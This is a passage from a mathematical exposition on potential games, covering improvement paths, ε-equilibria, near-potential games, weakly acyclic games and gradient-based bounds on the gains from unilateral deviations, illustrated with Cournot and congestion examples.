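Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that every finite game with the finite improvement property has a generalised ordinal potential. Milchtaich gives a short construction in which $\Phi(x)$ is minus the number of moves in the longest improvement path that starts at $x$.

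This number is finite. If a path could return to a profile, the players could repeat the loop for ever, which the finite improvement property rules out. So no path visits a profile twice, and none has more moves than there are profiles. Now suppose a player gains by a move from $x$ to $y$. Putting that move in front of the longest path from $y$ gives a path from $x$ that is one move longer, so

$$\Phi(y)\ge\Phi(x)+1.$$

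Every gain therefore raises $\Phi$, which is what a generalised ordinal potential requires. The value is 0 at the equilibria and negative everywhere else.

The result does not extend to ordinal potentials. Monderer and Shapley's counterexample is the two-by-two game that separated the two kinds of potential earlier:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

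The only improving moves are the three that lead from the top left profile around to the top right, so no improvement path is longer than three moves, and the construction gives values from −3 to 0. But the game has no ordinal potential, because the column player is indifferent between the two top profiles.

If no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies, every deviation that doesn't raise the player's payoff lowers it. Reversing a losing deviation is a gain, and $\Phi$ rises with every gain, so $\Phi$ must fall when the player makes the losing deviation. $\Phi$ therefore rises and falls with the deviating player's payoff, which makes it an ordinal potential. In such games, the finite improvement property holds exactly when an ordinal potential exists.

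The converse is useful when nobody can guess a potential but a direct argument rules out cycles. Milchtaich gives an example from congestion games in which players value resources differently. Suppose there are only two resources, each player uses one of them, and no player ever benefits from more crowding. If there were a cycle of gains, resource 2 would have the most users at some point in it. The last player to move has just joined resource 2, and so preferred it at its most crowded to resource 1 at its emptiest. At every other point in the cycle, resource 2 is no worse for that player and resource 1 is no better. The player therefore never gains by going back to resource 1, which the cycle would require, so there can be no such cycle. These games therefore have a generalised ordinal potential, although the proof doesn't construct one. With three resources the argument fails, as the six-move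 cycle in the previous section showed.

### Endless improvement

A potential still rules out cycles when players have infinitely many strategies, but an improving path can go on forever without repeating a profile. Suppose a single player chooses a number $x$ and receives $-x^2$. This payoff is an exact potential, with its maximum at 0. If she moves from 1 + 1/2 to 1 + 1/4, then to 1 + 1/8, and so on, every move raises her payoff, first from −2.25 to about −1.56 and then to about −1.27. But her choices approach 1, where her payoff is −1 and she could still gain 1 by moving to 0.

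The trouble is that her gains shrink too fast. There are infinitely many of them, and they add up to only 1.25.

Requiring best responses would take this player to 0 at once, but in general it does not guarantee that play stops either. If the three firms start at zero output and take turns choosing their best responses, they first produce 6, 3 and 1.5 units, and firm 1 then cuts back to 3.75. The quantities approach $(3,3,3)$ but never reach it.

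### Counting only gains above ε

The repair is to ignore small gains. Suppose a game has an exact potential that is bounded above, and players move only when they gain more than some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Each move then raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Since $\Phi$ cannot pass its least upper bound, $\sup\Phi$, the number of moves $k$ satisfies

$$k<\frac{\sup\Phi-\Phi(\text{start})}{\varepsilon}$$

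whenever anybody moves at all. Play continues as long as some player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, so it stops at an ε-equilibrium.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the single player who starts at 1.5 makes fewer than 225 moves. She can follow her old path as far as 1 + 1/128, where the next step would gain less than 0.01. She must then make some larger move, because she could still gain more than 1 by jumping to 0.

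In the market, if $\varepsilon=1$ and the firms start from zero output, the bound allows fewer than 54 moves. If the firms take turns choosing best responses and skip any that gain 1 or less, they make five moves, with gains of 36, 9, 2.25, about 5.06 and about 1.27. They stop at $(3.75,\,3,\,2.625)$, where no firm can gain more than about 0.32 by moving.

The potential must be bounded above, and an upper bound on the payoffs is not enough. Norde and Tijs (1996), in *Determinateness of Strategic Games with a Potential*, give a game in which player 1 names a whole number $i$ and player 2 names a whole number $j$. If the numbers match, player 1 receives 0 and player 2 receives −1. If $j = i + 1$, these payoffs are swapped. At all other pairs both payoffs are negative, and they fall without limit as the numbers grow. From (1, 1), player 2 gains 1 by moving to 2, player 1 gains 1 by following,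 player 2 gains 1 by moving to 3, and so on forever. The exact potential rises by 1 with every move, but neither player ever receives more than 0, because each move lowers the other player's payoff by as much as it raises the mover's.

If payoffs are bounded above and below, a sequence of moves that each gain the mover at least $\varepsilon$ must end. Suppose each of the $n$ players has payoffs within a range of width $R$. At most $n$ unilateral deviations lead from any profile to any other, and each changes $\Phi$ by at most $R$. So $\Phi$ varies by at most $nR$, and play stops after at most $nR/\varepsilon$ moves.

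With a weighted potential, a gain above $\varepsilon$ for player $i$ raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/w_i$, so the bound on the number of moves is multiplied by the largest weight.

A bounded ordinal potential does not guarantee an ε-equilibrium. In the earlier game where two players name positive whole numbers and receive $i-j$ and $j-i$, the function $-1/(i+j)$ is an ordinal potential that never exceeds 0, but either player can always gain 1,000 by naming a number 1,000 higher. A bounded generalised ordinal potential does not guarantee an ε-equilibrium even when the payoffs are bounded too. Norde and Tijs recall a game of Abraham Wald's in which whoever names the smaller number pays the other player one dollar. A player can gain only by naming a higher number, so $-1/(i+j)$ rises with every gain. But a player who is losing or tied can always gain at least a dollar, so there is no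 ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. In both games the potential's increases shrink towards zero while the gains do not.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) applies the ε-argument to a model of web publishers that compete for citations in AI-generated answers. Each publisher's document is a point in a bounded space. The publisher's payoff is its share of the attribution, minus a penalty for moving away from its original document. If the system uses every document to write the answer, and attribution falls linearly with a document's distance from that answer, the game has an exact potential. Play therefore stops if publishers move only when they gain more than ε.

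Dekel and colleagues simulate five publishers and ignore gains of up to one millionth. With these settings, the potential starts no lower than −1 and never exceeds 0, which allows almost a million moves, but simulated play settled within the cap of 1,000. The result depends on the system using every document. Dekel and colleagues show that if it draws on only the few closest to the user's question, as retrieval systems usually do, an exact potential need not exist and improving moves can go on for ever.

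### Games that nearly have a potential

The same argument tolerates errors in the potential. Suppose that, for every unilateral deviation, the mover's change in payoff and the change in $\Phi$ differ by at most $\delta$. A move that gains more than $\delta+\eta$, with $\eta>0$, then raises $\Phi$ by more than $\eta$. If players make only such moves and $\Phi$ is bounded above, play stops at a $(\delta+\eta)$-equilibrium after at most

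$$\frac{\sup\Phi-\Phi(\text{start})}{\eta}$$

moves. Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, state this as a theorem for best responses in games played on intervals, and call $\Phi$ an α-potential function, with α in place of δ.

A larger $\eta$ makes play stop sooner, but players may then still have larger gains available from deviating. No choice of $\eta$ brings the guarantee below $\delta$, because a move that gains less than $\delta$ may lower $\Phi$.

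It matters that the nearby potential is exact. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, show how fragile the ordinal kind is with a game in which $t$ is a number close to zero:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | $t$, 2 |

If $t=0.01$, every improvement path ends when both players choose B. If $t=-0.01$, the row player gains 0.01 by switching from that profile to A. The column player then gains 1 by switching to A, the row player gains 1 by returning to B, and the column player gains 2 by returning to B. These moves can repeat forever. Changing one payoff by 0.02 therefore removes the ordinal potential, and players repeatedly reach a profile from which one of them can gain 2. Neither game is close to having an exact potential. When $t=0.01$, the payoff changes around the cycle sum to 3.99 instead of 0, so any candidate potential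 must be wrong by almost 1 on at least one of the four moves.

For finite games near an exact potential game, Candogan and colleagues also consider players who take every gain, however small. At each step, a randomly chosen player makes a better response, or a best response, if there is one. With probability 1, play eventually enters the set of $\delta h$-equilibria and never leaves it, where $h$ is the number of strategy profiles.

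The reason is that small gains can lower the potential only slowly. Play eventually settles into a group of profiles that it keeps revisiting, or comes to rest at an equilibrium. Suppose that at some profile in the group a player can gain $a$. Play can make that move and later return, in a loop of $N\le h$ moves. The move that gains $a$ raises $\Phi$ by at least $a-\delta$, and each of the other $N-1$ moves lowers it by at most $\delta$. Since $\Phi$ must end where it started,

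$$a-\delta\le(N-1)\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\le N\delta\le h\delta.$$

The factor $h$ makes the guarantee much weaker when players follow every gain. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 profiles, so with an error of 0.01 in the potential, they are guaranteed only a 10.24-equilibrium. If they ignore gains below 0.02, they reach a 0.02-equilibrium in the same game.

In a small game with large incentives the guarantee can still identify the outcome. Candogan and colleagues describe two people who can each work, shirk at the office or shirk at home:

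| | Work | Office | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 90, 90 | −12, −12 | 48, 48 |
| **Office** | −12, −12 | 1, −1 | 24, 24 |
| **Home** | 48, 48 | 24, 24 | 1, −1 |

The payoff changes around the cycle of four profiles in which both shirk sum to 4 or −4, depending on the direction, so the game has no exact potential. (The paper calls this an improvement cycle, but two of its four moves are losses.) Replacing the payoffs of 1 and −1 with zeros gives both players the same payoff at every profile, and this common payoff is an exact potential. The replacement changes no gain by more than 1, so $\delta=1$, and since there are nine profiles, play ends in the set of 9-equilibria. The only 9-equilibrium is the profile in which both work, because at every other profile some player can gain at least 24.

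In this example the nearby potential game is easy to see. In general, a computer can find the nearest one by solving a convex optimisation problem, because the equations that define exact potential games are linear.

The paper also analyzes logit response and fictitious play. In logit response, a randomly chosen player picks each strategy with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, so better strategies are more likely, and a small $\tau$ makes mistakes rare. In an exact potential game, the long-run probability of a profile is proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$, so play concentrates on the maxima of $\Phi$ as $\tau$ shrinks. In a near-potential game, it concentrates on profiles whose potential is within $4\delta(h-1)$ of the maximum. This margin is 32 in the example, and again only the profile where both players work qualifies. In fictitious play, each player responds to how often the others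 have used each strategy so far. For the example, the bound shows that both players work at least 88% of the time in the long run.

### When only some paths reach an equilibrium

In a weakly acyclic game, improving moves can cycle forever, but from every profile at least one improvement path leads to an equilibrium. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), Johnston, Savery and colleagues credit Peyton Young with introducing the concept to the study of play over time in 1993.

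Milchtaich's 1996 paper on congestion games has an example with three players and three resources, in which even best responses can cycle. Each player dislikes one of the resources so much that they never choose it, and ranks the remaining options as follows:

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3 alone | 2 alone | 2 shared | 3 shared |
| **Player 2** | 1 alone | 3 alone | 3 shared | 1 shared |
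| **Player 3** | 2 alone | 1 alone | 1 shared | 2 shared |

If play starts at (2, 1, 1) and the players take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, it runs

$$(2,1,1)\to(3,1,1)\to(3,3,1)\to(3,3,2)\to(2,3,2)\to(2,1,2)\to(2,1,1)$$

and never stops. But at each of these six profiles, exactly two players can gain. The best response of one continues the cycle, while that of the other leads straight to an equilibrium, either (3, 1, 2) or (2, 3, 1). If a coin toss decides which of them moves, the chance that play is still cycling after ten moves is 1 in 1,024.

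Milchtaich proves that in every congestion game of this type, with $n$ players who each choose one of $r$ resources, some sequence of at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ best responses leads from any profile to an equilibrium. The rest of the argument works for any finite weakly acyclic game. Suppose that from every profile some path of at most $L$ improving moves reaches an equilibrium, and that each move on these paths is chosen with probability at least $p$. Then each block of $L$ moves reaches an equilibrium with probability at least $p^L$. The probability of not reaching one in $m$ successive blocks is at most $(1-p^L)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

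This proves that random play stops, but the bound gives little indication of when. For three players and three resources, $L$ can be as large as 18, and if $p$ is one third, $p^L$ is then about 1 in 387 million.

Weakly acyclic games have a kind of potential too. Let $\Phi(x)$ be minus the number of moves in the shortest improvement path from $x$ to an equilibrium. At every profile that is not an equilibrium, some improving move raises $\Phi$, though others may lower it. Milchtaich calls a function with this property a weak potential, and shows that a finite game has one exactly when it is weakly acyclic. We can therefore prove that a finite game is weakly acyclic by finding a weak potential.

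Some sufficient conditions need no such function. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) proves that a game is weakly acyclic if it has exactly one equilibrium and so does every smaller game made by deleting strategies while leaving each player at least one. It is not enough for each of these games to have at least one equilibrium.

Finite games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves are another large class of weakly acyclic games, but their best responses can cycle. For example, a customer chooses between two shops with the same owner, who has a pricing plan for each. The owner gains by raising the price in the shop the customer chose, and can cut the price in the empty shop at the same time without gaining or losing anything. The customer then switches shops, and the owner reverses the prices. If the owner only raised prices,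 both shops would soon charge the high price and play would stop.

Weak acyclicity is far more common than a potential. Johnston and colleagues count the games in which no player is indifferent between two of their own strategies and at least one equilibrium exists. Of these games, with a fixed number of strategies per player, the share that are not weakly acyclic shrinks exponentially as the number of players $n$ grows. The share with an ordinal potential shrinks much faster, and is at most $e^{-cn2^n}$ for some positive constant $c$. These are proportions of all possible rankings of outcomes, but games that people write down to model something have more structure.

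Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, fix the number of players and let the number of strategies grow. With many strategies, in about 98.7% of three-player games that have an equilibrium, best responses can lead from any non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium, not just one. With four players, the exceptions are about 1 in 50,000. Among two-player games that have an equilibrium, the share in which best responses can always reach an equilibrium falls to zero as the number of strategies grows, but the share rises to one if players may also make better responses that are not best.

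## How much a single player gains by moving

Play stops if players ignore gains below ε, but this does not show which players still have a worthwhile move or what that move is. When strategies are quantities and the potential is smooth, the gradient shows both. A player can gain at least a certain amount in one move if her payoff is steep in her own strategy and she has room to move in the direction that raises it. This minimum gain depends only on the slope, the smoothness constant and the limits on her strategy.

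The inequalities are standard in optimisation, where computers often improve a function by changing one variable or block of variables at a time. In a potential game, each block is one player's strategy, and changing it is a unilateral deviation. Wright (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, proves the bound for unconstrained moves by simplifying an analysis by Yurii Nesterov. According to Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Nesterov's work gave such methods a theoretical basis, where before they had been heuristics. The bound for limited strategy sets comes from a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues (2013), in *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs*, adapted it to change one block at a time. These works cover minimisation, so their signs are reversed here.

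### The central inequality

Suppose the game has an exact potential $\Phi$ and player $i$'s strategy set is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let the player move from $x_i$ to $x_i+d$ along that line. When she has covered a fraction $t$ of the way, the potential is rising at the rate

$$\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x_i+td,\,x_{-i}),\,d\rangle.$$

At the start this rate is $\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),d\rangle$. By then she has moved a distance $t\|d\|$, so her part of the gradient has changed by at most $L_it\|d\|$, and the rate has fallen by at most $L_it\|d\|^2$. Adding up the rates from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives

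$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi(x_i+d,\,x_{-i})-\Phi(x)&\ge\int_0^1\big[\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),d\rangle-L_it\|d\|^2\big]dt\\
&=\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),d\rangle-\tfrac{L_i}{2}\|d\|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The left side also equals the player's change in payoff, and she can calculate the right side from her own payoff without knowing the potential.

Only one player moves, so the own-strategy constant $L_i$ is enough. If the Cournot market had 100 firms, $L_i$ would still be 2 but the joint constant $L$ would be 101, so using $L$ would make the subtracted term about 50 times too large.

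*A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) points out that $L_i$ may depend on the other players' strategies. For example, if two players both receive $x_1-x_1^2x_2/2$ and $x_2$ is positive, then $L_1=x_2$. For a single move, we can use the value of $L_i$ at the others' current strategies, but to bound a sequence of moves, we need a constant that works at every profile the players may visit.

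### Moves without constraints

If nothing limits the player's move, the right side of the inequality is largest at $d=\nabla_i\Phi(x)/L_i$. The first term is then $\|\nabla_i\Phi(x)\|^2/L_i$ and the second is half of that, so the gain is at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla_i\Phi(x)\|^2}{2L_i}.$$

Wright's version uses the largest of the $L_i$ for every variable, which is simpler but gives a smaller bound for the others.

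Now let the three firms in the Cournot market start at zero output, with firm 1 moving first. The slope of its profit is 12 and $L_1=2$, so the bound is

$$\frac{12^2}{2\cdot2}=36.$$

This bound comes from a step of 12/2 = 6 units. When the other firms produce nothing, firm 1's profit is $q_1(12-q_1)$, which has a maximum of 36 at six units, so the bound equals the actual gain.

The bound is exact here because the profit is quadratic in the firm's own quantity. Its second derivative is −2 everywhere, so throughout the move the slope falls at the fastest rate that $L_1=2$ allows. The only inequality in the derivation then becomes an equality, and the profit after a move of $d$ units is exactly $12d-d^2$. If the slope fell more slowly for part of the move, the firm would gain more than the bound. With several variables per player, a quadratic payoff makes the bound exact only if the gradient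 points in the direction where the payoff curves down fastest.

The length of the step matters too. A step of $\alpha\nabla_i\Phi(x)$ gains at least

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\alpha L_i}{2}\Big)\|\nabla_i\Phi(x)\|^2,$$

which is positive as long as $\alpha$ is below $2/L_i$. At $\alpha=1$, which is $2/L_1$ in the market, firm 1 would jump from 0 to 12 units, drive the price down to its unit cost and gain nothing.

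A best response gains at least as much as any other move by the same player, so all the lower bounds in this section hold for best responses, but not for every better response. The player with payoff $-x^2$ who crept from 1.5 towards 1 had $L_i=2$. Near 1, the slope of her payoff is close to −2 and the bound is close to 1, which is about what she would gain by moving to 0. Her gains shrank towards zero because her moves were much smaller than the one that gives the bound.

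### Moves on a bounded strategy set

A player whose payoff has a steep slope may still gain nothing by moving, because a constraint can block the direction that raises the payoff. Suppose firm 1 can make at most 4 units, is already making 4, and the other firms sell nothing. The slope of its profit is 4, and the formula for unconstrained moves gives a gain of 16/4 = 4. But the firm cannot raise output, and cutting it would lower profit, so it can gain nothing.

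The linear gap takes such limits into account. It is the most that player $i$ could gain if the potential were replaced by its tangent:

$$g_i(x)=\max_{s_i}\,\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),\,s_i-x_i\rangle,$$

where $s_i$ ranges over the player's strategies. At the firm's capacity of 4 the gap is zero. In general, let $s_i$ be a strategy that attains the maximum, the best linear target, and let the player move a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it. The distance to the target is at most the diameter $D_i$ of her strategy set, so the central inequality gives a gain of at least

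$$\gamma g_i-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}L_iD_i^2.$$

Without the limit $\gamma\le1$, the best fraction would be $g_i/(L_iD_i^2)$. If this is at most 1, using it gives a gain of at least $g_i^2/(2L_iD_i^2)$. If it is more than 1, the player moves all the way to the target. Then $L_iD_i^2$ is less than $g_i$, so the gain is more than $g_i-g_i/2=g_i/2$. In either case the gain is at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{g_i}{2},\;\frac{g_i^2}{2L_iD_i^2}\right\}.$$

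In the Cournot market, no firm can earn a positive profit by selling more than 12 units, so we can limit each firm's output to between 0 and 12 units. At zero output, firm 1's best linear target is 12 units, and its gap is 12 × 12 = 144. Since $L_1D_1^2$ = 2 × 144 = 288, the best step is 144/288, or half of the way to the target, which again takes the firm to 6 units. The bound is 144²/576 = 36, the same as before.

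The target need not be the best one. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues allow a target that attains only a fraction $\nu$ of the gap. Replacing $g_i$ with $\nu g_i$ in the proof shows that a target that attains half the gap still guarantees at least a quarter of the original bound.

Papers on the Frank–Wolfe method usually replace $L_iD_i^2$ with the curvature constant $C_i$. This is the smallest number such that, when player $i$ moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from any strategy to any other, the potential ends up at most $\gamma^2C_i/2$ below its tangent. The same proof then gives a gain of at least $g_i^2/(2C_i)$ when $g_i\le C_i$, as stated in *Minding the Gaps for Block Frank-Wolfe Optimization of Structured SVMs* (Osokin, Alayrac and colleagues, 2016).

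$C_i$ is never larger than $L_iD_i^2$ and can be much smaller. Suppose a player chooses $a$ between 0 and 0.1 and $b$ between 0 and 1, and the quadratic part of her payoff is $-50a^2-b^2/2$. Then $L_i=100$ and $D_i^2=1.01$, so $L_iD_i^2=101$. The curvature constant $C_i$ is the largest possible value of $100(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2$, where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes in the two variables, so $C_i=2$. If we measured $a$ in units a tenth as large, $L_i$ would be 1 and $D_i^2$ would be 2, so their product would fall to 2. $C_i$ would still be 2, because it doesn't depend on the units of the variables.

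### Projected steps

There is another way to respect the limits on a strategy. The player takes the unconstrained step $\nabla_i\Phi(x)/L_i$ and, if it leads outside her strategy set, goes to the nearest point $y_i$ inside it. If $d=y_i-x_i$ is the resulting move, she gains at least

$$\frac{L_i}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

The proof uses a property of nearest points in a convex set. The line from $y_i$ to the point outside makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from $y_i$ to any point $z_i$ of the set, since otherwise some point on the way to $z_i$ would be nearer. In symbols,

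$$\Big\langle x_i+\tfrac{1}{L_i}\nabla_i\Phi(x)-y_i,\;z_i-y_i\Big\rangle\le0.$$

Setting $z_i=x_i$ and rearranging gives $\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),d\rangle\ge L_i\|d\|^2$. The first term in the central inequality is therefore at least twice the second, so the gain is at least $L_i\|d\|^2/2$.

This bound can be well below the actual gain when a limit shortens the step. Suppose the market is at zero output and firm 1 can make only one unit, so its step is 1 instead of 6. The firm gains 11, but this bound is only 1. The linear gap is 12, which gives a bound of 6.

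The projected step itself is still a good move, because it makes the right side of the central inequality as large as possible. To see this, we can rewrite that side as

$$\frac{\|\nabla_i\Phi(x)\|^2}{2L_i}-\frac{L_i}{2}\Big\|d-\frac{\nabla_i\Phi(x)}{L_i}\Big\|^2.$$

It is largest for the projected step, which ends as close as possible to where the unconstrained step would have ended. So the lower bound from the linear gap also holds for the projected step.

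If a player's projected step is short, she also has little left to gain to first order. For any strategy $z_i$, the angle property gives $\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),z_i-y_i\rangle\le L_iD_i\|d\|$. Her part of the gradient changes by at most $L_i\|d\|$ between $x_i$ and $y_i$, which adds at most another $L_iD_i\|d\|$, so her linear gap after the step is at most $2L_iD_i\|d\|$. If this gap is still above some ε, the step was longer than $\varepsilon/(2L_iD_i)$ and gained more than $\varepsilon^2/(8L_iD_i^2)$.

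Which move to use depends on the strategy set. The unconstrained formula is simplest if the step stays inside the set. The projected step suits intervals, boxes and balls, where the nearest point is easy to find. It also works on unbounded sets, where the linear gap may be infinite. Wang, Sadhanala and colleagues (2016) point out in *Parallel and Distributed Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* that finding the nearest point in more complicated sets can be slow or practically impossible, while the best linear target may be easy to find. They list routing as one application. A player who divides traffic among the routes through a large network may have millions of routes, but a shortest-path calculation finds the best linear target without listing them all.

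### From gradients to incentives

We write $r_i(x)$ for the most player $i$ can gain by deviating from $x$. A profile is an ε-equilibrium when no player's $r_i$ exceeds ε, so we need to compare $r_i$ with $g_i$ to tell from the gradient whether a profile is one.

If $\Phi$ is concave in player $i$'s own strategy, it never rises above its tangent as she moves, so for every strategy $y_i$

$$\Phi(y_i,x_{-i})-\Phi(x)\le\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),\,y_i-x_i\rangle\le g_i(x).$$

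Hence $r_i\le g_i$. This holds even without concavity in all strategies together, but that concavity will let us add up the gaps over players and bound the potential's distance from its maximum.

In the other direction, a best response gains at least the smaller of $g_i/2$ and $g_i^2/(2L_iD_i^2)$. If $g_i/2$ is the smaller, then $g_i\le2r_i$. Otherwise $g_i^2\le2L_iD_i^2r_i$. Together these give

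$$g_i\le\max\big\{2r_i,\;D_i\sqrt{2L_ir_i}\big\},$$

and this half needs only smoothness. When both halves apply, $r_i$ is zero exactly when $g_i$ is, so the equilibria are the profiles at which every player's gap is zero.

The square root makes a difference when gains are small. In the market with quantities up to 12, a firm that can gain at most 0.01 may have a gap of up to $12\sqrt{0.04}=2.4$. This does happen. If the other two firms sell 11.8 units and firm 1 sells none, the slope of its profit is 0.2 and its gap is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. But its best response is only 0.1 units, which would earn it 0.01. A small gap therefore guarantees a small incentive of the same size or less, while a small incentive allows a much larger gap. (When a player chooses probabilities over a list of options, her expected payoff is linear in them, so $L_i=0$ and the two quantities are equal.)

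The same comparison explains a rule in the work on near-potential games by Rokade and colleagues. Their α-potential function has slopes that differ from the players' payoff slopes by at most $\alpha/D$, where $D$ is the width of the widest strategy interval. Suppose a player's payoff has slope $v$ and she takes a step of $v/L_i$, where $L_i$ is the constant for the potential. If she stays inside her interval, the central inequality shows that the potential rises by at least

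$$\frac{|v|}{2L_i}\Big(|v|-\frac{2\alpha}{D}\Big).$$

This is positive when $|v|$ exceeds $2\alpha/D$, and in the gradient version of their algorithm players move only when it does. If $|v|$ is at or below the threshold and the payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, she can gain at most $|v|D\le2\alpha$. This is why the algorithm's guarantee is a 2α-equilibrium, and why it assumes concave payoffs. (Their players move at the same time, so the full proof uses the joint constant $L$.)

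### When the payoff is not concave

Without concavity in the player's own strategy, a zero gap means only that no small move raises the player's payoff to first order. By smoothness, a move of length $\|d\|$ can then gain at most $L_i\|d\|^2/2$, but this bound grows with the length of the move, so a long move may still gain a lot. Suppose a single player chooses $x$ between −2 and 3 and receives $x^3-3x$. The slope is zero at −1 and 1, so the gap is zero at both points. At −1 any small move lowers her payoff, but a jump to 3 raises it from 2 to 18. At 1 even small moves help, since the payoff is at a local minimum there.

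If a player's payoff is pseudoconcave in her own strategy, a condition weaker than concavity, a zero gap means that she cannot gain by moving. Pseudoconcavity requires the payoff to slope upwards in the direction of every strategy that would give her a higher payoff. If she could gain by moving, some direction would have a positive slope and the gap could not be zero. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) proves the corresponding result for games in which players minimise costs: the profiles with no first-order improvement are exactly the equilibria.

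However, pseudoconcavity does not guarantee that $r_i\le g_i$. For example, the payoff $e^{-x^2}$ is pseudoconcave, with a single peak at 0. If a player can choose any number from −5 to 5, the slope at 5 is so slight that her gap there is only about 1.4 billionths, yet she could gain almost 1 by moving to 0. To conclude from a small positive gap that a player can gain little, we also need a bound on how much $r_i$ can exceed $g_i$.

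*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses such a bound for games played over many periods. Each player's best gain is at most a constant times the linear gap, a first-order measure of how far she could improve. Optimisers call this property gradient domination. The proof then bounds the gap by the length of a projected step and uses the smoothness of the potential to show that the steps become short. The constant would be 1 under concavity but can be large without it, in which case the gap must be correspondingly smaller to guarantee an ε-equilibrium.

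### Without smoothness

Smoothness rules out payoffs that are steep right up to their peak. If a player's payoff is $-|x|$ and she is at $x = 0.001$, the slope is −1, but she can gain only 0.001. Closer to zero, the possible gain becomes arbitrarily small while the slope stays the same, so the slope alone cannot give a positive lower bound on the gain.

A payoff can fail to be smooth in a milder way, even if its slope is continuous. For the payoff $-\tfrac23|x|^{3/2}$, the slope at $x$ has size $\sqrt{|x|}$, and the player can gain at most two thirds of the cube of that size. When the slope has size 0.01, this is less than a millionth. With a smooth payoff that has $L_i=1$ and the same slope, an unconstrained player could gain at least 0.00005, or 75 times as much.

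Gasnikov and colleagues describe a scale of conditions between these extremes, known as Hölder continuity of the gradient. For one player's moves, the condition is that her part of the gradient changes by at most $H_i\|d\|^\nu$ over a distance $\|d\|$, for some $\nu$ between 0 and 1. Smoothness is the case $\nu=1$. When $\nu>0$, the argument for unconstrained moves still works, with the subtracted term now $H_i\|d\|^{1+\nu}/(1+\nu)$. Choosing the best step length gives a gain of at least

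$$\frac{\nu}{1+\nu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_i\Phi(x)\|^{1+1/\nu}}{H_i^{1/\nu}}.$$

With $\nu=1/2$ the exponent is 3, as in the example. The gain is still positive wherever the slope is not zero, but it shrinks faster as the slope falls. A proof that counts moves will therefore give a much larger upper bound on their number.

### Weights and other potentials

With a weighted potential, the lower bounds on the rise in $\Phi$ do not change if $g_i$ and $L_i$ refer to $\Phi$, and multiplying them by the player's weight $w_i$ gives her gain in payoff. If we start from her payoff instead, with slope $v_i$ and smoothness constant $M_i$, an unconstrained best response raises her payoff by at least $\|v_i\|^2/(2M_i)$ and the potential by at least

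$$\frac{\|v_i\|^2}{2w_iM_i}.$$

Suppose firm 1 counts its profit in cents while the potential remains in dollars, so that $w_1=100$. At zero output, its profit has slope 1,200 and smoothness constant 200, so the firm gains at least 1,200²/400 = 3,600 cents. Dividing by $w_1$ shows that the potential rises by at least 36 dollars, as before. Without this division, we would overstate the rise by a factor of 100.

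An ordinal potential allows no such conversion between a player's gain and the rise in the potential. If the player's payoff is smooth, the central inequality still gives a lower bound on her gain, because its proof uses only how that payoff changes with her strategy. But it gives no lower bound on the rise in the potential.

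## When every equilibrium maximises the potential

Every maximum of the potential is an equilibrium, but the investment game described earlier also has an equilibrium with a lower potential. If strategies are quantities and the potential is differentiable and concave, every equilibrium maximises the potential.

Suppose each player has a convex strategy set and may choose any strategy in it, whatever the others do. If the game has an exact potential $\Phi$ that is differentiable and jointly concave in the players' strategies, then a profile is an equilibrium if and only if it maximises $\Phi$.

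Only one direction needs a proof. Let $x$ be an equilibrium and $y$ any other profile. Player $i$ cannot gain by moving a short way from $x_i$ towards $y_i$, so the potential does not slope upwards in that direction:

$$\langle\nabla_i\Phi(x),\,y_i-x_i\rangle\le0.$$

Adding these inequalities over all players gives $\langle\nabla\Phi(x),\,y-x\rangle\le0$. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

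$$\Phi(y)\le\Phi(x)+\langle\nabla\Phi(x),\,y-x\rangle\le\Phi(x).$$

Each player's equilibrium condition concerns only her own moves, but when $\Phi$ is differentiable, its slope in a joint direction is the sum of its slopes in the individual directions. So if no player can raise $\Phi$ alone, no small joint move raises it to first order. Since $\Phi$ is concave, it follows that no joint move of any size raises it. *Correlated equilibrium and concave games* (Ui, 2007) derives the result from the same first-order conditions and credits it to *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (Neyman, 1997).

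The players must be able to choose independently. Suppose two players share one unit of capacity, so that $x_1+x_2\le1$, and $\Phi=x_1+2x_2$. If player 1 uses the whole unit, she can only lower $\Phi$ by changing her choice, and player 2 cannot move. This is therefore an equilibrium with a potential of 1, although the potential would be 2 if player 2 used the whole unit instead.

The proof also covers weighted and ordinal potentials, because it needs only one property from the game: at an equilibrium, no player can raise $\Phi$ by deviating alone. It fails for generalised ordinal potentials. Voorneveld's counterexample is a game in which every player always receives 0.

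### One equilibrium or many

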